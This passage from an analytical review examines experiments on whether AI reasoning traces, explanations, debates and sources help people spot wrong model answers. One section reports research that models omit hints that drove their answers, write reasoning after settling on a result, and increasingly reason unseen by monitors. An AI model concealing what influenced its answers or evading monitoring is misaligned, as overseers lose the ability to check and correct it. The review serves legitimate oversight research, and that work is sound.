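Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. They write that traces and one-sided explanations raised it significantly above the answer-only level. But in their results, the answer-only group had the highest false trust, which they attribute to people's limited knowledge.

False trust also depends on how often people accept answers. Suppose one person accepts 90% of right answers and 76% of wrong ones, and another accepts 30% and 14%. Both have about the same *d′* as the trace group, and with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, they make 57% and 58% correct judgments. But the first person's false trust is 76/166, or 46%, and the second's is 14/44, or 32%. The second person looks less gullible only because they reject most answers, including 70% of the right ones.

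False trust also depends on the model's accuracy. If the model were right 95% of the time and the trace group accepted answers at the same rates, the group's false trust would fall from 42% to under 4%. The group would still accept more than half of the wrong answers.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing the model's answer, participants said whether they knew the solution immediately, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem. The percentage of correct judgments differed sharply between these cases.

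| Group | Knew it | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When people knew the solution, no display helped them judge answers better than seeing the answer alone, as one would expect from Fok and Weld's argument about checking. On the other problems, the answer-only group did slightly worse than chance, and every group that saw a display did better. This is some evidence that the displays carried information, because people had little else to judge by.

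Finer comparisons between the groups are risky. Palod and colleagues recommend showing arguments on both sides to people who can't solve the problem. Among such people, the group shown the trace did about two points better than the group shown both arguments, but that difference means very little. The figures for familiar problems are even less reliable, because they may be based on very few judgments. For example, 8 correct judgments out of 13 would give the reported 61.5%.

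### Rejecting a wrong answer does not correct it

The trace group's 60.4% against the model's 50% does not show that people and the model together beat the model alone, because the participants only had to say yes or no. In a real exam, someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

Let *w* be the share of wrong answers that people accept, and *k* the share of rejected wrong answers that they manage to replace with the right one. The recovery rate *r* is then *k*(1 − *w*), and the formula for the team's accuracy becomes

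*T* = *ap* + *k*(1 − *w*)(1 − *p*)

Setting *k* to 1 in the expression for *T* gives the share of correct judgments, which is therefore the highest score the team could reach. For the trace group, *T* = 0.375 + 0.23*k*. To beat the model's 50%, people in this group would have to find the right answer more than 54% of the times they correctly rejected the model's answer. The two-sided group would need more than 61%, and the answer-only group more than 86%.

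People who reject the model's answer but can't solve the problem themselves would mostly be guessing. With four options and one ruled out, a guess is right a third of the time, and the trace group would score 45%, below the model. On JEE problems that ask for a number, a guess would hardly ever be right. Rejecting a right answer always loses the point, so someone who would have to guess among the three remaining options should reject an answer only if they are at least 75% sure it is wrong.

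In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 200 people estimated the chance that an older model's answer was right and then gave their own answer. People shown the model's ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they would rate the right one as likelier to be correct about 60% of the time. Most people then kept the model's answer. Of every 100 answers that people changed, 39 had been right. The other 61 had been wrong, and people corrected 33 of them, a *k* of 54%. People's final accuracy was slightly lower than the models', at 51% against 52% for GPT-3.5 and 45% against 47% for PaLM 2.

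People may also fail to act on what they notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. Experts agreed more with a correct AI rating than with a wrong one 77% of the time. But they revised their own ratings after only 17% of the correct AI ratings and 21% of the wrong ones.

The JEE engineering-exam experiment can't show synergy because it has no final answers to score and no group that worked without the model. Cohen and colleagues did ask for final answers, so their law-test result is better evidence on this point. The JEE figures can still set a limit on synergy. At the trace group's acceptance rates, people would improve on the model only if it was right less than about 65% of the time, even if they corrected every wrong answer they rejected. Those rates might change with a more accurate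 model, but to improve on it, people would have to stop rejecting a quarter of its right answers.

Detecting errors is still useful when a person can do something other than guess. A student who doubts an answer can ask a teacher, and a company can send doubtful cases to a specialist. How useful this is depends on how many right answers people send for checking along with the wrong ones.

### Showing arguments for and against

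Palod and colleagues favour showing arguments for and against an answer to reduce false trust. They describe this as the only display that led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones, but by their figures summaries also did both, to a lesser extent. People shown both sides accepted wrong answers 7.1 percentage points less often than people shown the trace, but they also accepted right answers 7.3 points less often. These differences nearly cancel if the model is right half the time. If the model were right more often and these rates held, people would judge more answers correctly with the trace.

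One of the experiment's problems, an integral, shows how arguments for and against an answer might help someone who can't do the calculation. R1's answer, π²/4 − 2, was right. The case against it listed mistakes someone could make, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one part, but identified none in R1's answer. A reader who noticed this would have some reason to accept the answer. The method relies on readers being able to see that the case for the wrong side is weaker.

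Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked people to judge claims based on Wikipedia, with 16 people in each group. One group read ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Another read its arguments for and against the claim, without a verdict. When the one-sided explanation was wrong, people who read it judged correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 56% for people who read both sides. When the explanation was right, they judged correctly 87% of the time, compared with 73% for people who read both sides.

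One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. ChatGPT's argument for the claim repeated that he was third, and its argument against gave his true rank, fifth. Both sounded plausible, and some readers believed the wrong one. At other times ChatGPT failed to argue the side it had been given, so both arguments reached the same verdict, which people sensibly adopted.

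At these rates, the two-sided group would outscore the one-sided group only if the model were right less than 60% of the time. ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so the two-sided group would have scored about 69% overall. The one-sided group scored 74%, and both scores are lower than ChatGPT's own.

Earlier results were also discouraging. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people arguments for a right and a wrong answer to a question about a long text they had not read in full, but the arguments did not help them answer (*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*). The same group found that adding a round of counterarguments made no difference either (*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, 2022).

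*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is the closest later test because it reports how the model scored alone. The researchers gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could chat with an older OpenAI model, and half first read its arguments for both options. Those who read the arguments got 73% right and the others got 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone got 75%. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help people when the model was wrong, as Si and colleagues had also found.

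When a question has only two options, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so *k* is 1. People still didn't beat the model. Some of their apparent corrections also came from the model. Recchia and colleagues examined 72 conversations in which people ended up right even though the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model had supported the right answer when participants asked it again.

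Two studies of AI debate are more favourable. In a debate, two copies of a model argue opposite sides over several rounds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) found that debates raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 from 63.2% to 70.1%, while a single AI adviser left it about the same (61.4% before, 60.0% after). *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people on little-known scientific and technological developments, and deliberately included many who started with false beliefs. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and did not improve with a single adviser.

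In both studies, the researchers told the single adviser which side to argue, so that it was right half the time. A product that explains its own answers is usually right more often than that, so these comparisons probably overstate what people would gain from hearing both sides. The debates also didn't bring people near the accuracy of AI working alone. Carro and colleagues asked five commercial models to choose between the same kinds of statements without any debate, and the models were right 85% to 93% of the time.

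## Finding the mistake in a displayed chain of reasoning

A person who reads a model's reasoning can correct its answers only after noticing that something is wrong. Most of the experiments so far recorded whether people accepted an answer, but not whether they had found the mistake behind it. Other researchers have shown people chains of reasoning with a known mistake to test whether they could find it. These chains are usually a few tidy steps long, so the mistakes were probably easier to find than in a trace of several thousand words.

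### Missing steps are the hardest to notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 online workers one chain of reasoning each. The chain went with a picture and a short description of a situation, and it argued that the behaviour in it was morally acceptable or unacceptable. Some chains were intact. In the others the researchers had planted one error:

- an omission, which removed a step that the argument needed
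- a contradiction, which made two parts of the argument conflict
- an invented detail, which appeared in neither the picture nor the description

Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

| Chain | Flagged an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
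| Intact | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People noticed about two-thirds of the contradictions and invented details, but far fewer of the missing steps. Even when the chain of reasoning was intact, 15.5% of people flagged an error, so removing a step led only about one more person in four to flag one. The researchers also asked people directly whether there was an error, so people reading an ordinary chatbot reply would probably notice fewer errors.

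Omissions were also the most common error in unaltered reasoning from six models. Some omissions may be harmless, because people often leave out steps that any reader can fill in. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a participant who accepted such a chain may not have overlooked anything.

As checkers, the models also missed omissions more often than contradictions, finding 30% to 68% of omissions and 70% to 94% of contradictions. They found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when the prompt listed the kinds of error to look for, with false alarms at 20% in both cases. A similar list might help human readers, but the experiment didn't test that.

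People who missed a planted error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system almost as much as people who had read a chain with no planted error. Park and colleagues conclude that trust mostly reflects whether people agree with the verdict, regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Their main evidence is a correlation of 0.82 between agreement and trust. But a high correlation is unsurprising, because someone who agrees with one judgment will naturally expect to agree with similar ones.

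The link between agreement and missed errors is weaker (a correlation of −0.29). People who agree with a verdict may read the argument for it less critically, or people who find an error may then rightly doubt the verdict. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It also can't produce a joint score, because people may reasonably disagree about the moral questions.

### What a reader has to do

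Readers can miss a mistake even when the explanation contains the numbers that reveal it. In another experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked people whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The model answered yes, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

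The model's figures, 213 million people in Brazil and 430 million in South America, are roughly right, but they don't support its answer that Brazil has more than two-thirds of the continent's people. Brazil has about half. To catch the mistake, a reader has to work out that share, which the explanation doesn't give, and compare it with two-thirds. The arithmetic is easy, but nothing in the text prompts the reader to do it. A format that made the model write the division as a separate step would put "213 ÷ 430 = 50%" directly above "more than two-thirds: yes".

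The mistake would be harder to catch if the explanation had put South America's population at 300 million. Brazil's share would then be 71%, and every step would fit the answer, so rearranging the steps would not reveal the problem. The reader would have to look up the population.

Suppose the explanation had said only that Brazil, with 213 million people, is by far the largest country in South America. That is true and contradicts nothing, but the total is missing. A format with a labelled space for each number the question requires would help readers notice the omission, because the space for the total would be empty.

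### Rearranging the steps and adding to them

Some formats seem to help people find mistakes. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave 125 students solutions to school mathematics problems. One group read the solutions as plain text. The other three groups each used an interactive version of the same reasoning, with a summary of the problem beside it and each quantity in the same colour in both. One version showed highlighted text a step at a time, another looked like a short computer program, and the third showed the steps as a diagram of connected boxes.

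| Format | Judged the solution correctly | Located the faulty step | Seconds per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The figures for judging solutions are hard to interpret because nine of every ten solutions were wrong. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, more than any group did. The interactive formats may have made students more suspicious without helping them tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment could barely measure how often students called correct solutions wrong.

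The figures for locating the faulty step are better evidence. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a suspicious student who guessed would have picked the right one about a fifth of the time. (The researchers report the same statistic, 13.12, for their overall tests of accuracy, location and time, so some of those results are probably misprints. Their separate comparisons with plain text also favour the interactive formats for accuracy and location.)

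People liked a different redesign, but it didn't improve their judgment. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026), a model wrote each step so that a reader could check it without the others. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier ones it relied on. If they found a mistake, they could explain it to the model, which then redid the solution from that point. Eighty people each checked four school mathematics solutions, two of them wrong. The 37 people with the new format rated it easier to use and more useful than the 43 with ordinary step-by-step text rated theirs. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

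Schröppel also measured how often people's feedback led the model to the right answer, which is close to the recovery rate (*r*). In the group with ordinary text, 24 of 43 people recognised at least one of the two wrong solutions, and their feedback led to a right answer 60% of the time. With the new format, 13 of 37 recognised one, and their feedback led to a right answer 36% of the time. So people recovered at most about 33% of the wrong answers with ordinary text and 13% with the new format. The groups were too small to show that the new format did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. The new solutions were about three times as long, which may have cancelled any benefit from the clearer structure.

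*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats of reasoning, all written by GPT-5. Fifty people recruited through university classes each looked for errors in six versions of one problem, some intact and some with a planted mistake.

| Format | Flagged an intact chain | Located the planted error | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
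| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| A plan, then the solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |
| The majority answer from several attempts | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| A direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |

People did best with plain reasoning, although slightly more of them, by only two out of 50, preferred the format with a plan. The false alarms are also few, since the percentages for these two formats fit 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 26. The difference in locating errors is too large to attribute to small counts. However, people saw the same problem six times, so an error in one version may have stood out against the others, which would make all the rates higher than in ordinary use.

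False alarms can lower *a*. Suppose that people correct every error they locate and discard every right answer whose reasoning they flag. With plain reasoning, *r* would be 95.5% and *a* would be 92.3%, so the team would beat any model that is right less than about 93% of the time. With the plan format, that threshold would be about 75%. But a reader who suspects one step of a calculation can redo it and find that it was right, so some false alarms would only take extra time.

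Plain text did worst in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues and best in the one by Lim and colleagues. This is probably because Zhou's interactive formats rearranged the same steps, while the planned and template formats gave people more to read and check. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking much easier. It also fits Schröppel's result with longer solutions. But the three experiments differ in many other ways, and none tested layout and length separately.

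### Sources and visible contradictions

A link to a reliable source can show a reader that a plausible figure is false, which no layout can do. Kim and colleagues tested such links in an experiment that included the question about Brazil. They gave 308 people eight yes-or-no questions on little-known facts, each with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

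The researchers gave ChatGPT an answer and asked it to explain why that answer was correct, so the explanations were written after the fact. The last column below is the average of the two columns before it because Theta was right on half the questions.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers kept (*a*) | Wrong answers corrected (*r*) | Team's score (Theta alone: 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
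| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations led people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. Sources alone led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People with sources scored slightly higher than Theta, but the 2.6-point lead could be due to chance. At these acceptance rates, they would outperform a model only if it were right less than about 54% of the time.

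These low scores partly reflect the choice of questions. The study used questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible than the right one. When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones.

People also made little use of the sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. The people who opened links may simply have been more careful, so the links may have helped less than this difference suggests. Most of those who opened a link still gave the wrong answer, although the sources were real and generally accurate. Users of a product with invented or irrelevant links would presumably do worse.

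Contradictions within an explanation also helped people catch wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including the one about Brazil. People agreed with 70% of these wrong answers, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent and 73% when there was no explanation. Some participants said they compared the two population figures and saw that Brazil's share was closer to half.

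The evidence for this effect comes from only three questions, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those questions may have differed from the rest in other ways. Surprisingly many people still accepted the answers, even though each explanation was only a paragraph long and Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice the contradictions. The researchers suggest that software could find and highlight such contradictions.

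### Confident wording

Park and colleagues made the same chains of reasoning sound confident or hesitant by adding words such as "definitely" or "might". People flagged an error in 50.4% of the hesitant chains, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

The researchers interpret this drop as people checking less carefully. But people flagged errors in about 58% of the flawed chains on average, which is higher than the percentage for any of the three tones, so the tone percentages appear to include chains without errors. Some of the drop could be a fall in false alarms, which would be an improvement. The researchers report that confident wording had its largest effect on omissions, so it probably led people to miss some real errors too.

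In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that adding a sentence about certainty to the end of the reasoning changed how often people accepted the answer. Their 68 participants accepted 96% of answers when the sentence expressed confidence, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% when it expressed doubt. The researchers had assigned these sentences without regard to whether the reasoning was sound, so they were no help in judging it.

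The experiment also shows how finding an error can mislead people. The researchers paired flawed reasoning with correct answers. In one example, the model placed Miami in California but correctly concluded that Miami is not on the West Coast. People accepted 86% of answers with flawed reasoning and 94% of those with sound reasoning. People who rejected an answer because they noticed the flaw lost a point.

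### Whether the text contains the mistake

In all these experiments, the researchers had planted the mistake in a flawed chain or checked that it was there, but a real trace may leave out whatever led the model to its answer. Researchers test for this by adding a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. In an example from *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), the model switches to the hinted answer, but its trace stays almost the same and never mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews such experiments and cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models mention their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time.

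*Lie to Me* (2026) reports the same problem across several families of models, although some omit the hint much more often than others. The models also acknowledged the hint more often in their reasoning than in the answer text, so a user who sees only the answer is even less likely to discover what influenced it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes evidence that a model may settle on its answer early and then continue to write reasoning that reads as if the question were still open.

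A trace that omits the real cause of an answer can still help a reader check it, at least in subjects like mathematics. True statements and valid steps can't lead to a false conclusion, so a complete argument for a wrong answer must contain a false statement or an invalid step, even if a hint was the real cause of the answer. The reader can find that flaw without knowing about the hint. But the flaw may be a missing step, which readers in Park's experiment were worst at noticing.

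Many everyday questions have no such proof. A model that recommends one of two flats might list only true advantages and not mention that the user had seemed to prefer it. The reader could check every sentence and find no mistake.

Full traces are also unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) showed people five simple questions about when events happened, with answers and reasoning. Separate groups of 25 saw DeepSeek R1's raw traces, summaries of them, after-the-fact explanations, or short chains that a program had built from the relevant facts. On a five-point scale, people rated their understanding of the reasoning 3.46 for the raw traces and 4.55 for the summaries. They found the raw traces the most mentally demanding and the most frustrating.

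The researchers asked for ratings but did not test whether people could find mistakes. People who read a summary might feel they understand the reasoning better and still miss an error the summary left out. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw R1's full traces judged slightly more answers correctly than people who saw summaries, though the difference could be due to chance.

Bhambri and colleagues also trained four small models on each kind of text. Three were most accurate after training on the raw traces, which people had found hardest to follow. The researchers conclude that developers should write separate explanations for users and treat traces as a tool for the model. Separate explanations would be easier to read, but an explanation written after the answer may justify a mistake that the trace would have exposed.

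Models may do some of their reasoning without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that models are becoming harder to oversee. A news report on its findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for those solved by the best earlier model.

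### Testing whether a justification helps

A text can be readable without helping anyone judge the answer. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a direct test. They compare judgments of an answer on its own with judgments of the same answer and its justification. They sort the cases into four groups, according to whether the answer was right and whether the judgment without the justification was correct. The score is the average accuracy of the judgments with the justification across the four groups:

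*v* = ¼(*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ + *v*₄)

Here *v*₁ is readers' accuracy with the justification on right answers they had accepted without it, *v*₂ on right answers they had rejected, *v*₃ on wrong answers they had accepted and *v*₄ on wrong answers they had rejected. If justifications persuade readers to accept every answer, accuracy is 1 on the right answers and 0 on the wrong ones. The average is then 0.5, the same as guessing, however accurate the model is.

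The researchers tested 19 students on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the small drop could be chance. The students were already good at judging these answers without justifications, so there was little room for improvement.

Language models did the judging for the rest of the study. Their judgments agreed only moderately with the students', so these results are weaker evidence about people. Standard training made the tested models much more accurate but did not make their justifications more useful for spotting errors. One small model's justifications became less useful after it learned from examples of preferred responses. They helped the judges recognise 60% of the wrong answers that had fooled them without a justification, down from 72%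 before that training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes every response more fluent and so removes clues that an answer is wrong.

Attempts to improve the justifications by rewriting them as numbered steps, in more formal language or in simpler words lowered every model's score on school mathematics and had mixed effects elsewhere. This is consistent with the benefit that Zhou and colleagues found for interactive displays, because a language model doesn't lose its place in a long text as a student might. Adding expressions of doubt to the answers in which a model was least confident did little, because the models were often confident in their wrong answers.

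The two methods that worked added new information. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out disagreements, which raised *v* by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones in the text, which raised *v* by 0.03 to 0.09. In the example about Brazil, this check could catch a false population figure that changing the layout would not reveal.

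But the same information could improve the model's answers without a reader. If a model has attempted a problem several times, it can submit its most common answer. A stronger model that can check every claim could often answer the question itself. A team that relies on such markings should therefore have to beat a model that uses the same extra attempts or the same fact-checker.

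## Hiring decisions in which the person knows something the model does not

A developer can give a model a fact-checker or extra attempts at a problem, after which a person who reads its reasoning may have nothing to add. The person is harder to replace when they know something the model hasn't been told. According to *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026), Hemmer and colleagues identified such differences in information as a source of synergy in 2024, along with differences in ability.

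Suppose a company rates job candidates from 1 to 5 on education, experience and an interview, and hires anyone whose ratings add up to at least 10. One candidate has a 4 for education and a 3 for experience, and the model isn't given the interview rating. If all five possible interview ratings are equally likely, three of them bring the total to at least 10, so the model should recommend hiring and will be right 60% of the time. A manager who knows the interview rating can be right every time by overruling the model when the rating is 1 or 2. In those cases the model's reasoning about education and experience may contain no mistakes, so the manager has to notice that it leaves out the interview.

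Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested whether seeing a model's reasoning makes people less likely to use knowledge of this kind.

### What the people and the model knew

In the experiment, 752 people played hiring managers and predicted whether a company would hire each candidate. About six in ten had some hiring experience. They earned $4, plus up to $3 in each half of the experiment for good decisions.

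The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had ratings for each candidate's education and experience, along with ten of the company's past decisions. In the first half, participants saw only these two ratings. In the second half, they also saw a third rating, and the researchers told them the model did not have it. Participants decided on each candidate before seeing the model's advice and could then change their decision.

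In the sample prompt that the researchers published, two of the ten past candidates had the same ratings, 3 for education and 2 for experience, but the company hired one and rejected the other. No rule based on those two ratings could get both outcomes right, which is why a third rating could matter.

One group of 250 people saw only the model's advice. Another 250 also saw brief reasoning, and 252 saw what the researchers called extensive reasoning. The text appeared at 20 words a second, several times faster than most people read. The group without reasoning watched a loading animation for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear, to keep waiting times similar.

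### Reasons chosen to support the advice

Even the extensive reasoning was much shorter than a reasoning trace. The researchers considered Gemini's full reasoning too long to show, so they had a model turn it into three short reasons supporting the decision. They prompted the model to write a first-person narrative that sounded as if the writer were still working out the answer. The result looked like a trace but was closer to the one-sided explanations in the engineering-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues. The brief version gave a single reason.

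In the published example, the candidate has a 1 for education and a 3 for experience, and the model's advice is not to hire. The brief reasoning is that the company rejected someone with the same experience and a 4 for education. That is true, but the company also hired someone with a 4 for education and a 2 for experience, so the rejection is weaker evidence against the new candidate than it seems. The extensive reasoning includes this hire, but only as another profile that the new candidate doesn't fit.

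The prompt for the brief version also required a clear decision and ruled out wording such as "difficult to decide". Because the reasoning was always worded confidently, participants could not use it to judge how close the decision was on education and experience alone. That was probably the most useful information it could have given someone who also had a third rating. The third rating should settle a close decision, but it would have to be extreme to reverse a clear one.

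### People overruled the model less often

| Shown with the model's advice | Agreement with the model, second half | Gain in accuracy from the first half to the second |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief reasoning | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

Both kinds of reasoning raised agreement by about four points, even though participants had already made a decision and knew the model lacked a relevant fact. Three reasons had almost the same effect as one. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning works as a persuasive shortcut and that the resulting trust "crowds out" people's own knowledge.

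Agreeing with the model more often is not harmful in itself. If the model was right about 82% of the time in the second half, the people who saw its reasoning agreed with it about as often as they should have, though not necessarily on the candidates it judged correctly.

For yes-or-no decisions, the earlier formula for the team's lead over the model takes a simple form. Let *D* be the share of cases in which people overrule the model, and *q* the share of those overrulings that are right. Then

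*T* − *p* = *Dq* − *D*(1 − *q*) = *D*(2*q* − 1)

People beat the model when more than half of their overrulings are right. In the second half, people overruled the model in 22.7% of decisions without reasoning and 18.3% with extensive reasoning (*D*). If 80% of the overrulings were right in both groups, the lead over the model would be 13.6 points without reasoning and 11.0 points with it. But if the overrulings that people gave up when shown extensive reasoning would have been right only half the time, giving them up would not reduce the lead.

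### Whether the reasoning crowded out people's knowledge

The main evidence for crowding out is that the third rating raised accuracy by 15.0 points for people who saw extensive reasoning, compared with 18.2 points for people who saw none. But a gain can be smaller either because accuracy with the rating is lower or because accuracy without it is higher. The scores below are invented to show both possibilities, and only the gains come from the experiment.

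| | First half | Second half | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 65.0% | 83.2% | 18.2 points |
| Extensive reasoning, if it crowds out knowledge | 65.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 points |
| Extensive reasoning, if it helps in the first half | 68.2% | 83.2% | 15.0 points |

In the bottom row, people who see the model's reasoning use the third rating as well as anyone else and end up equally accurate. They gain less because they had less room to improve.

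This could easily happen because people knew nothing in the first half that the model didn't, so following it more closely would have helped them if it weighed the two ratings better than they did. The reasoning also compared candidates with the company's past decisions, which may have taught people how the company chose. This learning could also explain some of the extra agreement in the second half, because people who had learned to weigh education and experience as the model did would agree with it more often before they saw its advice.

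The figures are also consistent with crowding out. Suppose the groups were equally accurate in the first half, and the only effect of reasoning in the second half was to make people give up some overrulings. People who saw extensive reasoning overruled the model 4.4 points less often, and their accuracy would have been 3.2 points lower. That would require about 86% of the overrulings they gave up to have been right, which is believable, since someone who overrules the model because of a fact it lacks will usually be right.

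The most direct test would look only at candidates for whom the third rating reverses the right decision. If people who saw the reasoning followed the model more often on those candidates, then the reasoning kept them from using what they knew. It would also help to know how many people changed a right first decision to a wrong one after reading the reasoning. The smaller gain can't settle the question, but neither it nor the higher agreement suggests that reasoning helped people use what they knew.

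### Beating the model is easier than beating the person

The gains suggest that people in every group beat the model in the second half. The model had the same two ratings throughout. If it was about as accurate in both halves, anyone less than 15 points behind it in the first half would have beaten it in the second. People had seen its advice in the first half too, so they were probably not that far behind.

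Synergy also requires people to do better with the advice than without it, which is the harder requirement to meet here. By the second half of the study, participants had every rating the model had, plus one more. An ideal reasoner learns nothing from a text based on facts they already have, as Guo and colleagues argued about explanations. The advice could therefore help only by correcting how people weighed education and experience.

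The experiment can measure this, because participants decided both before and after the advice. The gains don't show whether any group achieved synergy, because they compare the two halves rather than the decisions before and after the advice.

A manager could sensibly divide the work by treating the model's advice as a summary of education and experience, then judging whether the third rating is strong enough to overturn it. But the manager would need to know how close the decision was, and the displayed reasoning did not include that.

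### Answering before seeing the model's answer

Cognitive forcing designs interrupt people before they can accept the AI's answer automatically. One such design makes people commit to their own answer first, much as Fernandes and colleagues recommended. Others make people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. People tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it.

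Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Cognitive forcing may therefore be least helpful to the people most likely to accept an answer without thinking.

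The hiring experiment doesn't contradict the 2021 result. Everyone in it decided first, so it can't show how much they would have agreed with the model if they hadn't. It does show that people who decide first can still be swayed by a persuasive text. They have a decision to defend, but the model's reasoning gives them grounds to abandon it, and the procedure doesn't require them to explain why the third rating should or shouldn't matter.

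People can also give their own information too much weight. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which fact-checkers with an AI tool acted as if their private information was much more accurate than it was. This explained most of the difference between how they used the tool and the best way to use it. Someone who has just committed to an answer may be especially prone to this mistake, so answering first can lower *a* as well as raise *r*.

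### Counting the same facts twice

Even people with private information can make another mistake, which is to treat the model's advice as new evidence when it rests on facts they have already considered. Psychologists and economists call this correlation neglect.

Suppose a manager knows two things about a candidate. A strong reference, on its own, puts the odds of success at 3 to 1. A poor work test multiplies those odds by a quarter, which leaves 3 to 4, or a 43% chance of success, so the manager leans towards rejection.

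The model has seen only the reference, and it recommends hiring, with odds of success of 3 to 1. The manager has already taken the reference into account, so learns nothing new about the candidate from the recommendation. But a manager who treats it as a second, independent opinion multiplies the odds by three again, counting the reference twice and the work test only once. The odds become 9 to 4, a 69% chance of success, and the manager hires the candidate.

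Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, turned this idea into a mathematical model of yes-or-no decisions. A person and an AI each hold a number of clues. Four quantities describe the situation:

- *τ*ₕ and *τ*ₐ, the strength of the person's clues and of the AI's
- *λ*, the share of the AI's clues that the person already has
- *β*, the weight that the person gives the AI's evidence, where 1 means taking it at face value

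Either one alone is right with probability Φ(√(*τ*/2)), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a percentage. A person who ignores the overlap adds *β* times the AI's evidence to their own, and the team is then right with probability

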